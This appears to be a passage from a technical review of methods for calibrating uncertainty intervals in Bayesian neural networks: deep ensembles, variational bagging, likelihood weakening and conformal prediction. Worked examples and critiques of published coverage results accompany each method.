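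These results do not show that VIKING is better than a well-trained mean-field Gaussian. Shen and colleagues trained IVON for 200 passes through the data and reached a negative log-likelihood of 0.217 on CIFAR-10 with a network of about the same size. Fadel and colleagues trained it for 50 or 100 passes.

Some of the calibration errors that Fadel and colleagues report are also impossible under the usual definition. For the projection posterior on SVHN, the paper gives an error of 0.734, but with an accuracy of 0.949 and an average confidence of 0.948, the error can be at most about 0.10.

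VIKING needs about ten backward passes through the network for each weight draw, compared with one per step in ordinary training. It has run on a network with 21.7 million weights. Settings and starting values still matter. The KL term often dominated training, so Fadel and colleagues used KL weights of 0.0001 or less in their image tests. They always started $\sigma_{\text{im}}$ at about 0.14, because larger values disturbed the early fit. Starting from a partly trained ordinary network saved time, but starting from a fully converged one could cause the later ELBO training to get stuck.

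### Ensembles from different starts

When the posterior has several peaks that represent different curves, an ensemble helps but a richer covariance matrix does not. An ensemble pools the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting values. If the networks end on different peaks, the spread between their predictions shows how uncertain the curve still is given the data.

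In the network that computes $|x - k|$, a single variational fit finds one of two equally good peaks and gives either 1 ± 0.2 or 3 ± 0.2 at $x = 2$. If each of five runs is equally likely to find either peak, all five find the same one with probability 1/16. Otherwise, the pooled predictions include both values.

The pooled predictions are still not draws from the exact posterior, because the share of runs that reach a peak depends on the random starts and the optimiser, not on how much of the posterior probability lies around that peak. An ensemble also keeps any error that all its members share. If every run underfits because the network is very wide, or makes the same wrong predictions across a gap in the data, the members will agree and the interval will miss the true values.

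The evidence on coverage is encouraging but limited. In Yao and colleagues' simulation with few data in the middle third, an ensemble of ordinary networks had almost the same coverage as HMC and nearly twice that of Bayes by Backprop. But ensembles can also produce intervals with badly wrong widths. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021) tested ensembles of five networks that each predict a mean and a noise variance. On two datasets with very skewed measurements, the average widths were off by about two orders of magnitude, so the paper omits those results.

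The ensemble result in the comparison by Fadel and colleagues is hard to interpret. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the ensemble had a worse negative log-likelihood (0.670) than the average for single networks (0.410). An ensemble that averages its members' predicted probabilities cannot score worse than its members do on average. So either the five members were worse on average than the single networks, or the two scores were calculated differently.

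The computation needed for training and prediction grows in proportion to the number of networks, although the networks can be trained in parallel.

### Variational bagging

*Variational bagging* also pools several fits, but each fit uses a different resample of the training data. It draws $M$ points at random with replacement from the $N$ training points, fits a mean-field Gaussian to them, and repeats. The final distribution is an equally weighted mixture of the fits.

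The mixture can recover correlations that no single fit contains. Its covariance is the average covariance within the fits plus the covariance of their means. With a large sample and a correct model, resampling scatters the means in the same pattern as the exact posterior, including its correlations. For the two weights with a correlation of 0.9, the theory gives these variances for the prediction.

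| Input | Exact | Mean-field | Bagged, $M = N$ | Bagged, $M = 2N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.8 | 0.38 | 4.18 | 2.09 |
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.19 | 1.19 | 0.60 |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.29 |

With $M = N$, the bagged variance is too large at every input, so the intervals are too wide. The paper states that each weight's variance is exactly twice the correct value and recommends halving it, but the factor of two holds only for uncorrelated weights. In the example, the variance is 1.19 times the correct value, and halving it would make the interval too narrow again. The paper also gives a formula for choosing $M$, but the result depends on the quantity of interest, so, as with temperature scaling, no single value is right at every input. The formula gives $1.1N$ for the prediction at (1, 1) and $2.9N$ at (1, −1).

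The paper tested the method on fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers. The noise in the data had heavier tails than the Gaussian noise assumed by the model. Each bagged result used ten resampled datasets with $M = 2N$. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% observation intervals.

| True curve and noise | Plain variational inference | Variational bagging |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, Student-t noise | 93.8% | 94.6% |
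| Straight line, double-exponential noise | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| $\sin(x)/(1 + x^2)$, Student-t noise | 93.2% | 95.3% |
| $\sin(x)/(1 + x^2)$, double-exponential noise | 92.9% | 95.7% |
| Linear in seven inputs, Student-t noise | 93.0% | 94.8% |
| Linear in seven inputs, double-exponential noise | 93.5% | 95.0% |

Bagging brought the coverage closer to 95% in all six cases, but the plain intervals were at most 2.1 percentage points short. The paper measured coverage on the original data, which it had also used for fitting. With $M = 2N$, a resampled dataset leaves out any given point only about 14% of the time. The table also gives little evidence about function intervals, because noise can hide their failure to cover the true curve.

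Resampling cannot supply information about inputs where there are no data. If all the measurements in the two-weight model are at (1, −1), every resampled dataset has the same inputs and every fit has the same mean at (1, 1), so the variance there stays at 0.38 instead of the correct 3.8. In a network, refits may give different predictions in a gap in the data, especially if they also start from different values, but the large-sample theory does not guarantee that they will.

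The method requires one complete fit per resampled dataset. Five fits were often enough in the paper's experiments, but a simple test with two unknown means required about 30 to match the region that HMC gave.

### Weakening the likelihood

Another approach keeps the mean-field Gaussian and widens it by raising the likelihood to a power $\omega$ between 0 and 1. For a neural network, this has the same effect as a KL weight of $1/\omega$, so it is the opposite of cooling. Liu and Li (2025), in *Bend to Mend*, choose $\omega$ by estimating coverage from the data:

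1. Split the data into two halves and fit the first. Its posterior mean stands in for the unknown true value.
2. Resample the second half many times, fit each resampled dataset and compute a 95% interval from each fit.
3. Count the share of these intervals that contain the value from the first half.
4. Repeat for other values of $\omega$, and use the one whose share is closest to 95% to fit the full dataset.

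The best $\omega$ depends on the quantity of interest. In the large-sample example with a correlation of 0.9, the prediction at (1, 1) needs $\omega = 0.1$. The interval at (1, −1) is already too wide and would need $\omega = 1.9$, which is outside the range that Liu and Li allow. They store the fits for a grid of values, so a user can use a different $\omega$ for each quantity without refitting.

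They tested the method on mixture models, which describe data from several overlapping groups, not on neural networks. In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 observations, it raised coverage from well below the nominal 95% to about that level. On 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, the 95% interval for the share of long eruptions widened from 0.584–0.698 to 0.538–0.726.

Liu and Li also prove that the coverage approaches the nominal level as the dataset grows, but a simple case casts doubt on this. Suppose we are estimating the mean of $N$ measurements with known noise and a flat prior. The ordinary 95% interval is already correct, so $\omega$ should be 1. In step 3, however, the first half's value differs from the centre of a resampled interval because of three equal sources of variance: the errors of the two halves and the resampling. The interval is wide enough for only one of them.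 On average, about 74% of the resampled intervals contain the first half's value, however large $N$ is, so the method would tend to widen the interval unnecessarily.

The guarantee also requires the posterior mean to approach the true value for every $\omega$, so the method cannot correct an interval centred on the wrong value. In the linear network with 1,000 hidden units and a true value of 2.6, the best mean is zero at any KL weight of 1 or more. The interval cannot extend beyond the prior's ±1.96, so no permitted $\omega$ makes it contain 2.6. In a gap between clusters, the two halves of the data could also give the same wrong curve, so the estimated coverage would look good.

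The search takes a lot of computation for networks. With 100 values of $\omega$ and 100 resampled datasets for each, it requires more than 10,000 fits. At one minute per fit, that is about a week if the fits run one after another.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects an interval without asking why it was wrong. The usual version sets aside some measurements, the calibration set, before training. For each calibration point $(x, y)$, one takes the fitted interval from $l(x)$ to $u(x)$ and computes the score

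$$\max\bigl(l(x) - y,\; y - u(x)\bigr).$$

The score is positive if the measurement lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. With 99 calibration points and a 95% target, one sorts the scores and moves both ends of every new interval outward by the 95th smallest. If that score is negative, the intervals get narrower.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new point comes from the same source as the calibration points, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the adjusted interval contains the new measurement. The argument does not depend on the network, the prior or the quality of the variational fit.

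Dewolf and colleagues tested this correction on ten regression datasets with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage varied widely between methods and datasets before the correction and was much closer to 90% afterwards. Their methods included Gaussian processes, ensembles and dropout networks, but not mean-field Gaussians over network weights.

The correction takes little computation but uses up data. Dewolf and colleagues used half of their training data for calibration. A 95% target needs at least 19 calibration points, because with fewer the method returns an infinitely wide interval. The coverage guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 99 points, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

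Standard conformal prediction guarantees average coverage of new measurements drawn in the same way as the calibration data, but not coverage of the true curve at each input. In the earlier case, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the fitted curve is 0.3 too low, and the function interval extends 0.1 either side of the fitted curve. With many calibration points at that input, the correction would widen the observation interval from ±0.985 to about ±1.13, which would cover 95% of measurements there. The function interval would still miss the true curve. Calibrating it against the same noisy measurements would turn it into the observation interval of ±1.13.

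The guarantee for the true curve is weaker. If the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, an interval that misses the curve at some input also misses at least half of the measurements there. A valid 95% observation interval therefore misses the curve in at most 10% of cases on average. But the interval is at least roughly as wide as the spread of the noise, and the misses can all fall in one region.

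Suppose the fitted curve is off by 0.5 at the 2% of inputs that lie in a gap and correct at the rest. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and every observation interval extends 0.196 either side of the curve. Widening every interval to ±0.216 raises the average coverage to 95%, but the intervals in the gap still miss almost every measurement.

A common variant divides each score by the fitted standard deviation, so the correction is larger where the standard deviation is larger. This scaling does not help if the mean-field Gaussian gives a standard deviation as small in the gap as at the clusters. Calibrating the gap separately would work, but it requires measurements there, which could also be used to train the network.
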